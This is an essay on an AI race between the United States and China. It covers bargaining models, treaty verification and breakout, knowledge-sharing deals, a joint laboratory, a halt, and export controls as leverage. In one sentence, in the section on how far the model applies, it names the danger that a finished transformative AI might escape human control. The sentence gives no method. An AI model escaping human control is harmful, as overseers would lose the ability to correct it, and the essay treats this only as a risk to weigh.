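The right-hand side is the most that the leading state can believably offer. The state can hand over all of the present period's benefit, worth 1. For the future, it can believably promise only what it could not later take by force, because it would gain by breaking any larger promise.

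Suppose the lagging state can secure 0.3 a period, after subtracting the damage, by confronting the leading state now through sabotage, blockade or war. Confrontation is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the lagging state waits, AI will give the leading state the power to take everything, so F is 10 and the lagging state can count on nothing after today. The leading state's best believable offer is therefore 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 10) = 1. Even if the leading state gave up everything it has today, the lagging state would do better to confront it.

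If conflict leaves the leading state with 0.5 a period, the conflict destroys 0.2, and both states would be better off with a permanent split of 0.6 to 0.4. The leading state might sincerely want to promise that split, but the lagging state would have to rely entirely on the leading state's goodwill.

The outcome depends on how much the lagging state could still keep after the shift. If it could count on 0.25 a period, the best believable offer would be 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, which is more than 3, so a deal would be possible. The break-even point is about 0.22. The lagging state could therefore be safe enough to sign without being equal, as long as it had some power that the leading state couldn't take away.

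### When a pause lets the lagging state catch up

A pacing agreement can allow the lagging state to overtake the leading one. While the leading state holds back, its rival can copy published methods, build chips and steal secrets. A fixed cap on new models makes this likely because it stops the leading state first and lets the lagging state keep advancing until it reaches the cap too.

Suppose the leading state can secure 0.7 a period by racing on now, which is worth 7. If it pauses, the lagging state catches up and could then secure 0.5 a period. The lagging state can believably offer at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 5.5 in return for the pause, so the leading state refuses. If the pause would let the lagging state secure only 0.3 a period, the offer could be worth as much as 7.3, and the leading state could accept.

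The same calculation applies to both states, but their alternatives to a treaty differ. A lagging state that distrusts a promise has to do something drastic to protect itself, such as attacking data centres, while a leading state only has to carry on as before. So it probably takes less distrust to stop the leading state from signing than to make the lagging state attack.

### AI that speeds up AI research

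AI that does AI research could make a modest lead much more important. Suppose the lagging state is seven months behind when the leading state builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. By the time the lagging state builds an equally good model seven months later, the leading state has made what used to be fourteen months of progress. The gap in ability has doubled, even though the lagging state is still only seven months behind on the calendar, and each further speed-up would widen it again.

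Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how such a cycle could spread from software to the design and manufacture of chips. They think its early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for developers. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are opinions, and opinions about AI have changed a lot since 2023.

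A lead in research doesn't immediately become power over another state. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly.

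If these sceptics are right, a treaty becomes much easier to make, because Powell's condition depends on the size of the shift in a single period. In the earlier example, conflict would leave the leading state with 0.5 a period and the lagging state with 0.3. The condition would be met only if the leading state's secure share jumped from 0.5 to more than 0.78 before the two could renegotiate. If it rose by 0.05 a period, the leading state could make an acceptable offer at every step, even if it ended up just as dominant. The length of a period, meaning the time it takes to renegotiate, therefore matters. Washington and Moscow took two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972, to negotiate their first limits on strategic arms. Even a shift spread over two years would have finished before those talks did.

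States can also make the shift less damaging. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger to the belief that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the systems that AI depends on more resilient, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces harder to destroy. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In Powell's terms, resilience raises the share the lagging state could keep no matter what the leading state later decided.

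Chadefaux (2011) gives a more general reply in *Bargaining over power*. If a future shift in power is the problem, the rising state can give up some of that power now, for example by abandoning a weapons programme or withdrawing troops. Chadefaux proves that war never occurs in a two-period model with this option, however large or rapid the shift. In the case of AI, the leading state would surrender or disable chips as well as promise restraint.

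The proof depends on two states being able to trade power freely. Chadefaux also shows that other countries, domestic politics and problems of fungibility can make such trades too difficult to be worthwhile. All three problems apply to AI. The United States would have to consider Russia as well as China before giving up a military advantage. Companies own most of the chips. The basic model also separates what states enjoy from what makes them powerful, whereas the same chips can run a hospital's software or design a weapon. Researchers can't hand back what they know. Chadefaux's argument makes a deal about chips look more promising than a deal about intentions, but it doesn't guarantee that the two states can reach one.

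### Whether a lagging state would strike first

Preventive action, the use of force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger, is an old response to shifting power. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Chadefaux quotes, claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, though none of those powers had nuclear weapons.

Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring Moscow indefinitely would "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States chose to keep paying for deterrence. A race to build data centres for AI could become a similarly endless expense.

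Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity, citing Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take such a risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more dangerous.

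Powell showed that an advantage to striking first creates a commitment problem of its own, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose going first raises either side's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. If conflict would destroy less than about a sixth of what is at stake, at least one side would gain by attacking, however the stakes were divided. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, but a cyberattack that corrupted a training run might destroy much less, which makes sabotage easier to imagine than war. The attacker would still have to worry about retaliation and about whether the attack had worked.

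The lagging state's beliefs about AI matter as much as the facts. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US-based Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American progress closely through its intelligence services. It notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. That scepticism makes preventive action less likely for now, but it could disappear suddenly, leaving Chinese leaders little time to consider their response.

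*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure a rival that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the rival's survival. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work well, because a state with bad intentions would pay too. Such a state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, since it plans to dominate later. A public pledge puts a government's reputation at risk, but a state that no longer needs other states may not mind losing it.

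Their more hopeful point is that the rival may not be certain of the threat. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would gain one or use it. It may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the reassurance only has to last until then. Suppose the lagging state now enjoys 0.4 a period and could secure 0.3 a period by confronting. If it expects to lose everything next period with probability q, waiting is worth 0.4 + 3.6(1 − q). This exceeds the 3 it gets by confronting if q is below about 28 per cent. An assurance may therefore be enough for a state that doubts the threat, even if it would be worthless to one that was certain of it.

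### Withdrawal, secret violation and breakout

A government that has signed a treaty can later leave it, cheat on it, or comply while preparing to rush ahead. No higher authority can prevent this when the parties are great powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, one of the most ambitious draft treaties, makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council and supports each country's own efforts to check compliance.

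Arms treaties usually let a party withdraw lawfully, without breaking a promise, after a fixed notice period that is often six months. That was short but tolerable when a new missile took years to develop. But when two countries' best published models have been about seven months apart, six months is nearly the leading country's entire advantage.

Critics of AI treaties often cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five naval powers. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, uses it to warn that one party may leave and build freely while its former partners remain constrained. The commentary dates Japan's withdrawal and unrestricted building to 1934, but no party could end the treaty before the close of 1936, and ending it required two years' notice. Notice from one party ended the treaty for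 all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the others had two years' warning and were then free to build as well.

The think tank has a point about the consequences. Britain, France and the United States accepted new limits among themselves in 1936, and their shipyards had lost years of battleship work. But the limits allowed them to build larger ships if an outsider did, and they used that provision by 1938. Advance notice helps only if it is longer than the time the other parties need to respond, and for battleships even two years was barely enough.

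A secret violation is worse for the state that complies, because it may not know that it needs to respond. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded a huge weapons programme that was already decades old, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments had a warning in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the next year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the programme only in 1992. This history contradicts R Street's account, in which the programme began after the signature and the complying countries never saw the violation coming.

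The convention had no inspections, so this case is weak evidence about how an AI treaty with inspections would perform. The United States had also renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so it did not give them up because of the treaty. The case is still good evidence that a great power may cheat on a very large scale, and that a rival can suspect this for years without being able to prove it.

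David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that Moscow repeatedly exploited American compliance. He blames Russian violations for the US withdrawals from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range treaty ended in 2001, 13 years before the United States first accused Russia of violating it. Chinese negotiators could cite American examples, such as in 2002, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted missile defences that the treaty banned. Both governments can find reasons in past treaties to expect the other to leave when a treaty becomes inconvenient.

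A country can fully comply with a treaty and still be in a position to break out of it quickly. Suppose a pacing agreement forbids very large training runs but lets each country keep its chips to run the AI it already has. A country with a million chips like Nvidia's H200 could finish a run of 10^26 operations in three days and a run ten times larger in a month. Engineers would need extra time to prepare the data and make the chips work together, but they could do much of that in advance without breaking any rule. With only 100,000 chips, the larger run would take nearly ten months. The more chips a country lawfully keeps, the less time the other side has to react, so the leading state, which has more chips, could break out faster.

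### Successors, agencies and companies

A government that intends to keep its word may be unable to guarantee that its successor will. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A country's aims can change because new people take office or because the same people want more as their power grows. Even a rival that trusts today's leaders therefore has good reason to ask who will hold the advantage in five years.

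A US president can make an international agreement as a treaty in the constitutional sense, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. That is very hard to get in a divided Senate. The president can also make an executive agreement, either alone or with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress, which Richard Nixon obtained for the 1972 limits on offensive missiles. However, federal law bars the president from agreeing alone to reduce or limit armaments in a militarily significant way. Nobody has settled whether a commercial AI model counts as an armament.

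Senate approval does not make an agreement much more secure. In 2018 Donald Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, a political commitment that the Senate had never approved. But George W. Bush also withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it by 88 votes to 2. For Beijing, a Senate vote would be useful mainly as evidence that Democrats and Republicans both supported the agreement, which would make the next president less likely to want to leave it.

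In China the National People's Congress Standing Committee ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders make the real decision. They could easily join a treaty or leave it, and might leave with less public warning than an American debate would give. Xi has no term limit, which offers continuity, but a promise that depends on one leader can end if that leader changes his mind.

Even while the same leaders are in office, their officials may be unable to carry out the agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that in both governments, the people with authority are not the ones who know how to test frontier models.

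If the United States signed a treaty, no single US agency could currently tell Beijing with certainty that every American company was complying. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience of testing advanced AI models, but it can't block a release, and its arrangements with the leading companies are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new director after four days because of a previous job at Anthropic. An executive order in June created a classified process for judging which models have dangerous cyber abilities. The order encourages, but doesn't require, developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

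China also has many agencies with a stake in AI, including its internet regulator, its industry and science ministries, its security services and the military. Asia Society finds that no body has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. China's regulators answer to the Party, so no one could expect them to expose a violation that the leadership had ordered. The removal of the American director suggests that US evaluators can lose their independence too, although American courts, journalists and opposition politicians would be more likely to expose a violation.

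Party control can make compliance easier when Beijing wants it, but local governments don't always follow Beijing's orders. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment to protect their industries. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A provincial government proud of its leading AI company might protect it in the same way. But China's civil nuclear industry has worked with international inspectors for decades, so reliable checks may be possible even without independent regulators.

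A treaty binds the private companies that develop frontier models only through national law and enforcement. The United States relies on voluntary arrangements by choice, and its government can act faster when it wants to. Asia Society describes how the Commerce Department used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. But a pacing agreement would probably need new legislation, and companies could fight it in court or move work abroad.

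A rival may not distinguish between a company's violation and a government's. When AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, mastered the board game Go, Chinese military analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. If a laboratory secretly exceeded a limit, Beijing might conclude that Washington had approved it, and Washington would struggle to prove it hadn't known.

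### The case for talking without signing

For these reasons, some analysts think the two governments should hold talks but not agree to limits. This is close to present policy, since the governments have agreed to a dialogue but not to any limits on development. R Street welcomes such talks as a way to identify shared concerns and manage crises, but warns that they could gradually lead to enforceable limits. A country that kept to those limits would fall behind one that cheated, and if the United States restrained its own companies, others could use the time to catch up or overtake it.

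The argument is strongest where nobody can check compliance. R Street says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and that a compliant research programme looks the same as one breaking the rules. This is close to the truth for a new algorithm, which may need only a few researchers and a modest number of chips, but it is too strong for the largest training runs, which are hard to hide completely. So the objection rules out some treaties, particularly those that limit general research, but leaves open whether two states could verify a limit on very large runs.

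Trachtenberg's objection would remain even with good verification. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order and China wants to replace it, so they share no idea of stability that an agreement could serve. He accepts discussion but opposes turning it into negotiation, and repeats the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when countries need it least. However, Powell's model requires only that conflict would cause both sides some loss, so that both could gain by avoiding it, even if they want different worlds. Fundamental hostility makes promises harder to believe and an uncontrolled race more dangerous.

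Talk alone can't solve the commitment problem, because it doesn't change the later balance of power. In the first numerical example, the lagging state confronts its rival because it expects to be left with nothing. Friendly meetings might persuade it that the leading state would be generous, but they would not increase the share it could defend. Patell and Guest therefore treat private assurances as cheap talk, but they still see several uses for diplomacy. Repeated meetings provide some evidence of what a government wants and whether its aims are changing. They also let the leading state find out whether its rival believes its promises, and let both sides negotiate stronger ones, including terms that make cheating unprofitable.

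Refusing to sign a treaty also carries risks. R Street compares a treaty that one side breaks with a future in which the United States keeps its freedom to build, but China would keep that freedom too, and might race harder or turn to sabotage if it thought it was about to lose everything. Whether signing is riskier than refusing depends on how well each side could detect cheating and how quickly it could respond.

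Asia Society expects something more than a conversation but less than an arms-control treaty to emerge over at least one or two years. It would combine technical exchanges between testing bodies, political oversight, and narrow measures on dangers that both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each government could then learn whether the other's agencies can keep a small promise before relying on them for a larger one. This gradual approach makes sense if the balance of power shifts slowly. If AI begins to speed up its own development within those two years, the governments may need the larger promise before they have tested the smaller ones.

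## Terms that a leading and a lagging state might both accept

If two states froze their AI development where it stands, the lagging state would stay in second place for as long as the treaty lasted. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to that. Chinese commentators are already suspicious of American talk about slowing down. After the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Chinese experts said that both the calls and the opposition to them served to contain China (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). The broadcaster-linked account 玉渊谭天 had warned that safety talks could become one more attempt at containment (Thorbecke, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026).

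States sometimes accept second place if they get enough in return. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan about three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. In exchange, those two countries promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan safer in its own waters despite its smaller fleet. The bargain lasted until the mid-1930s, when Japan demanded equal limits and left after the others refused.

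A fixed cap on how capable models may be has the opposite problem, because it lets the lagging state catch up. Under either kind of limit, one state will want compensation, but it doesn't have to be enough to make the two equal. In the first bargaining example, the lagging state expected only 0.2 of the prize from racing, so it could gain from a treaty that gave it much less than half. But the leading state must not be able to take that share back easily.

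### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a deal in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the lagging state stops racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't making weapons. The paper is a draft marked as preliminary.

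Each state begins with a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units, and the leading state has more. The game then repeats the same steps in every period:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It also has a chance of causing an accident, which harms both states.
3. If a discovery takes a state past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, that state has built "transformative AI" and the race is over. The winner gets a benefit in every later period, and the loser bears a cost.
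4. If nobody has passed the threshold, the state that is ahead can give the other some of its knowledge.

Knowledge is also valuable before the race ends. The leading state keeps the whole benefit of a unit of knowledge that only it has, but the two states split the benefit if both have it. The leading state therefore loses half of the benefit by giving the unit away.

Under the deal, the lagging state does no research. Each time the leading state makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. It doesn't share the final discovery, the one that produces transformative AI. If the lagging state does any research, or the leading state fails to share, both return to racing permanently.

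The leading state gives up part of its income from AI and becomes certain to finish first. The lagging state gives up its chance of finishing first, but its knowledge grows, at no cost, as fast as if it had done its own research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leading state tries out new technology and the lagging state receives designs that have already worked.

This deal ends the race but leaves the leading state free to develop transformative AI as quickly as it likes. A pacing agreement would also require the leading state to promise to slow down. The deal might make that promise easier to give, since a state with no competitor has less reason to hurry.

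### Why payment in money can fail

Suppose the leading state paid the lagging state in money instead. The leading state would go on making discoveries while the lagging state made none, so ten discoveries would turn a gap of 2 units into a gap of 12. Eventually the lagging state would be too far behind for racing to be worthwhile, and the leading state could then stop paying without consequences.

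The lagging state can foresee this, so it would start racing shortly before the payments were due to stop. The leading state can foresee that too and would stop paying a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first, so the two states never make the deal. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the lagging state could take the money and race anyway.

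Sharing knowledge avoids this because the lagging state never falls further behind. Its threat to resume racing is as strong in the twentieth period as in the first, which gives the leading state a continuing reason to share. The leading state's promise is believable because the deal doesn't increase its power over the lagging state.

Stafford and Trager found cases in which deals based on money and deals based on knowledge both work, and others in which only money does. Knowledge has the advantage when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still a long way off, because the lagging state can then predict fairly accurately when the payments would end.

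### When the gap is too small or too large

In Stafford and Trager's model, a race is easiest to prevent when one side is far ahead, if ordinary AI discoveries are not very valuable. A lagging state that is far enough behind will then either accept a deal or drop out without one. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

If ordinary discoveries are more valuable, the lagging state will do research however far behind it is, because the discoveries alone justify the work. A deal may then be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which the paper calls the Goldilocks effect. The effect requires frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one of them brings transformative AI, and high stakes in finishing first. If ordinary discoveries are more valuable still, both states race at every gap.

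The paper illustrates the Goldilocks effect with a numerical example. A state that spends 1 on a period of research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery, and each advance at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of producing transformative AI. One state's research causes each side an average of 0.25 in accident damage a period. A unit of knowledge yields 0.9 a period. Winning is worth 1 a period and losing is worth −4, and each state values the next period at 0.95 times the present one.

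A deal holds at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1 the lagging state would break it, and at 3 or more the leading state would. Solving the model with the same numbers shows how strong each state's incentive is to keep or break the deal. The gains in this table are totals over the future, in multiples of the cost of one period's research.

| Gap | Lagging state's chance of winning a race | Lagging state's gain from keeping the deal | Leading state's gain from keeping the deal |
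|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

The lagging state's column is easy to understand, since a state with a 35 per cent chance of winning has more to give up than one with 17 per cent. The leading state's decision is more complicated. It would gain about 5.1 from a longer lead if it kept a discovery to itself, but it would also start a race and lose about 2.8 from its rival's accidents. If those were the only considerations, it would keep the discovery. At a gap of 2, the risk of being overtaken adds a loss of 3.1, which is just enough to make sharing worthwhile. At a gap of 3, that risk adds a loss of only 1.7, which is not enough.

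Higher stakes can therefore help. If losing lowers a state's payoff by 1 a period instead of 4, the leading state refuses to share at any gap, because it has too little to fear from a race. If losing lowers the payoff by 10, the workable gaps are 3 and 4. The leading state will share when it is further ahead, but the lagging state has to be further behind before it will give up its chance of winning.

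These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can say how many units separate the United States from China. But the result that either side could refuse a deal probably carries over to them. Chinese progress could make Washington more willing to negotiate while making Beijing less willing.

### How far the model applies to the United States and China

Two versions of the model allow cheating. In one, the lagging state can do research in secret but can't openly use what it discovers, and an accident would reveal the research. For some parameter values, the lagging state still gains by cheating, and the leading state, expecting this, never agrees to share. For others, the lagging state stays honest even without monitoring, because transformative AI is probably far off or because accidents are likely or damaging.

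In the other version, the leading state can hide its discoveries. The lagging state therefore can't demand a unit for each one, so the leading state hands over a unit on a fixed schedule. This works for some parameter values, but the deal can collapse if the leading state goes a long time without a discovery. It then runs out of things to share, and the lagging state can't tell whether it has been unlucky or is cheating.

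Both versions suggest that a treaty could survive imperfect checks. But in each version only one state's actions are hidden, and Stafford and Trager say that real governments will often need to be able to detect at least large-scale cheating.

The model also leaves out sabotage and war, which a desperate lagging state might prefer to either racing or a deal. The leading state in the model cannot choose to go slower or more carefully. The model includes accidents during the development of transformative AI but omits the danger that the finished system might escape human control. A deal that made sense in the model could therefore still be a bad one if it led the leading state to quickly build a system that nobody could control.

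Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as a unit of knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leading state could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or release particular milestones on a schedule. The date would be hard to choose. If China's best published models trail by about seven months, year-old American research would be of little use to Chinese developers, while three-month-old research could close more than half the gap. Private companies also own much of the research, and they would want payment or might go to court to block its release.

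*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objects to anything that would help China catch up. It argues that a smaller gap would make it easier for China to threaten the United States with AI and would win Chinese companies more business. It says that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to close the gap and is also stealing American technology. Some of the alleged theft is distillation, in which a developer trains its own AI on the answers of a rival's AI. In the model, sharing keeps the gap constant, so this objection is about cheating. China would catch up if it accepted American research and secretly continued its own. Theft also lowers the value of the offer to share research, since China has less reason to give up anything for knowledge it can get without permission.

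Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. Some were judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had reason to take their objections seriously. The final 1968 text obliged the treaty's members to help each other with peaceful nuclear technology.

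It isn't certain that this help led to much restraint. Stafford and Trager acknowledge one historian's view that the United States was not committed to providing assistance when it joined, and some evidence that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They reply that after India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers made help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, which persuaded some states to join.

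The Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker evidence of what a great power would accept. Many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and China has no such ally in AI. China was itself the lagging state in nuclear weapons in the 1960s. It tested a bomb in 1964 and joined the treaty only in 1992, as one of the recognised nuclear powers.

### A joint laboratory

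The two states could also develop advanced AI jointly, so that neither finishes behind the other. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed merging one of the best American AI companies with one of the best Chinese ones, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, whose merged company they called OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, so that it would have the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version.

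The proposal depends on software being copyable at almost no cost. A state that shares its best model keeps it, and the lagging state catches up immediately. But if each government only promised to share, it could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. A laboratory staffed by both countries would remove this doubt about its own models. If it were also the best laboratory in the world, neither country would need to worry much about models built elsewhere.

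An earlier article, Goldstein and Salib's *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), adds that the two countries could each appoint a chief executive and share control and profits equally. It also argues for cooperating when a race is close, using the example of a ten-mile footrace with a large prize in which the loser will be shot. A runner half a mile from the end may sensibly keep running if the opponent is still at the start, but two runners who are both at the start would do better to call the race off.

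A joint laboratory can suit close rivals even though a lagging state breaks Stafford and Trager's deal when the gap is only 1. Their deal gives the prize to the leading state, so a close rival has a lot to lose by accepting it. A joint laboratory shares the prize, so a state that is well ahead would have to give up much more than a close rival would. In the first bargaining example, racing was worth 0.6 to the leading state. An equal share would be worth only 0.5, so that state would refuse unless its losses from racing were more than 0.2 instead of 0.1.

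Washington's largest concession under the proposal would be computing power. Goldstein and Salib say that the two countries would have to split the compute for running models roughly equally, because a state that can run 10,000 times fewer copies of a model than its rival gets little protection from owning it. If the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and the split covers all of it, the United States would have to give China the use of about 45 per cent of its own compute.

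Chips in Nevada would remain under American control whatever the treaty said about sharing them, so China would probably want its half on Chinese soil. The United States could not then easily get those chips back if China left the partnership.

Each state would have reasons to stay in as long as the joint laboratory was ahead, since leaving would mean losing access to the best models and half of the best researchers. But to stay ahead, the laboratory would have to move as fast as any secret project or private company that might overtake it. Goldstein and Salib argue that a joint laboratory could develop AI more responsibly than two racing countries. This is plausible if both governments also restrain everyone else, but they would then need the kind of pacing agreement that the laboratory was meant to replace.

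### A halt for both sides

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the compute anyone could use to train a model and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could still use existing AI that is safe. These restrictions would last until researchers had found ways to deal with the dangers, which the proposal says could take decades. If it did, the governing council, with the two countries as its first members, would have to outlast many changes of government in Washington and probably several changes of leader in Beijing.

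How much each side gives up depends on how large a training run the treaty allows. If the limit is below the runs that companies in both countries have already done, neither country can use its chips to build a more capable model, so the lagging state no longer has to fear that its rival will pull away. The proposal accepts that the United States would lose its technological lead, but the United States could still run many more copies of existing models unless the treaty also divided up the chips. If the limit is higher, the lagging state gets time to catch up before it has to stop.

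A halt would protect both states from a danger that neither could remove by itself. They would keep the agreement if they believed the danger outweighed what they could gain by racing ahead alone. A government that didn't believe this would see the halt as a sacrifice with nothing in return, so this proposal depends more than the others on both governments agreeing about the risk.

Goldstein and Salib give another reason for calling AI disarmament a nonstarter. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the savings on houses and hospitals, whereas one that gives up more capable AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it might produce. This argument is less convincing against a halt that lets people keep today's models, because businesses and hospitals are still finding new uses for them. But it becomes stronger the longer the halt lasts. After ten years, each government could point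 to a long list of benefits its people had gone without, and would be more tempted to leave.

The proposal acknowledges most of these drawbacks, along with harm to industry and financial markets, the risk that inspections would leak secrets, and some risk of helping authoritarian governments, though it describes that last risk as smaller than on the present course. Its text is meant as an end goal, to be reached through a series of smaller steps. Those steps could show whether the two governments agree about the danger before either has given up much.

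### Export controls as leverage

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the United States should be prepared to use the threat of "throttling" to bring China to a deal in which both countries pace their development. The most obvious way to throttle Chinese AI is to restrict access to advanced chips. In return for slowing down, China would get relief from this pressure and an American slowdown. The United States could restore the restrictions if China cheated, and China could resume racing if the United States did.

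The threat of throttling would change the terms of a deal more than the chance of reaching one. In the first bargaining example, an agreement had to give the leading state between 0.6 and 0.8 of the prize. If throttling cut the lagging state's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.2, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9. The two states would have just as much room for agreement, but the terms would be better for the leading state. The threat would be more useful if China was refusing to negotiate because it was too confident of catching up.

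Carrying out the threat could be self-defeating because throttling widens the gap. In Stafford and Trager's worked case, a leading state that moves from 2 units ahead to 3 no longer has a reason to keep its side of the deal. China might therefore doubt that the United States would ever end a successful throttling campaign.

The United States already has extensive controls, but it has often changed them. In August 2025 it let the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain advanced AI chips to China if they paid 15 per cent of the revenue to the US Treasury, as Bauerle Danzman describes in *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, in return for a 25 per cent share of the revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers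 China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) noted reports that Beijing would limit purchases of some of these chips. A rule in January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers did. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) calculated that this could allow as many as two million sales.

In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, said that the new rule would stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions by renting computing power in other countries (BIS (2026) calls the chips "super intelligence" chips). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, sets out the main changes:

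- A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to Macau.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.
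- Most of a January 2025 rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system, is gone, including its controls on exporting model weights.

The limit for data centres is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. That is far too few chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, which suggests that the United States wants to control ordinary commercial use as well as the largest training runs.

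*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimated that strict enforcement of export controls and an end to H200 sales would double the American advantage in compute from 6 times China's total to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the advantage would be between 5 and 17 times, depending mainly on how many chips China could make itself. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud companies, the advantage would fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two is more likely than either.

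China's own chip production is therefore the main limit on American leverage. A threat to withhold chips is most powerful while China needs them, but each new restriction gives China another reason to make its own. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and others argue for selling China more chips to keep it dependent on American supply. Their opponents expect China to build its own chips anyway, and want to use the American advantage while it lasts.

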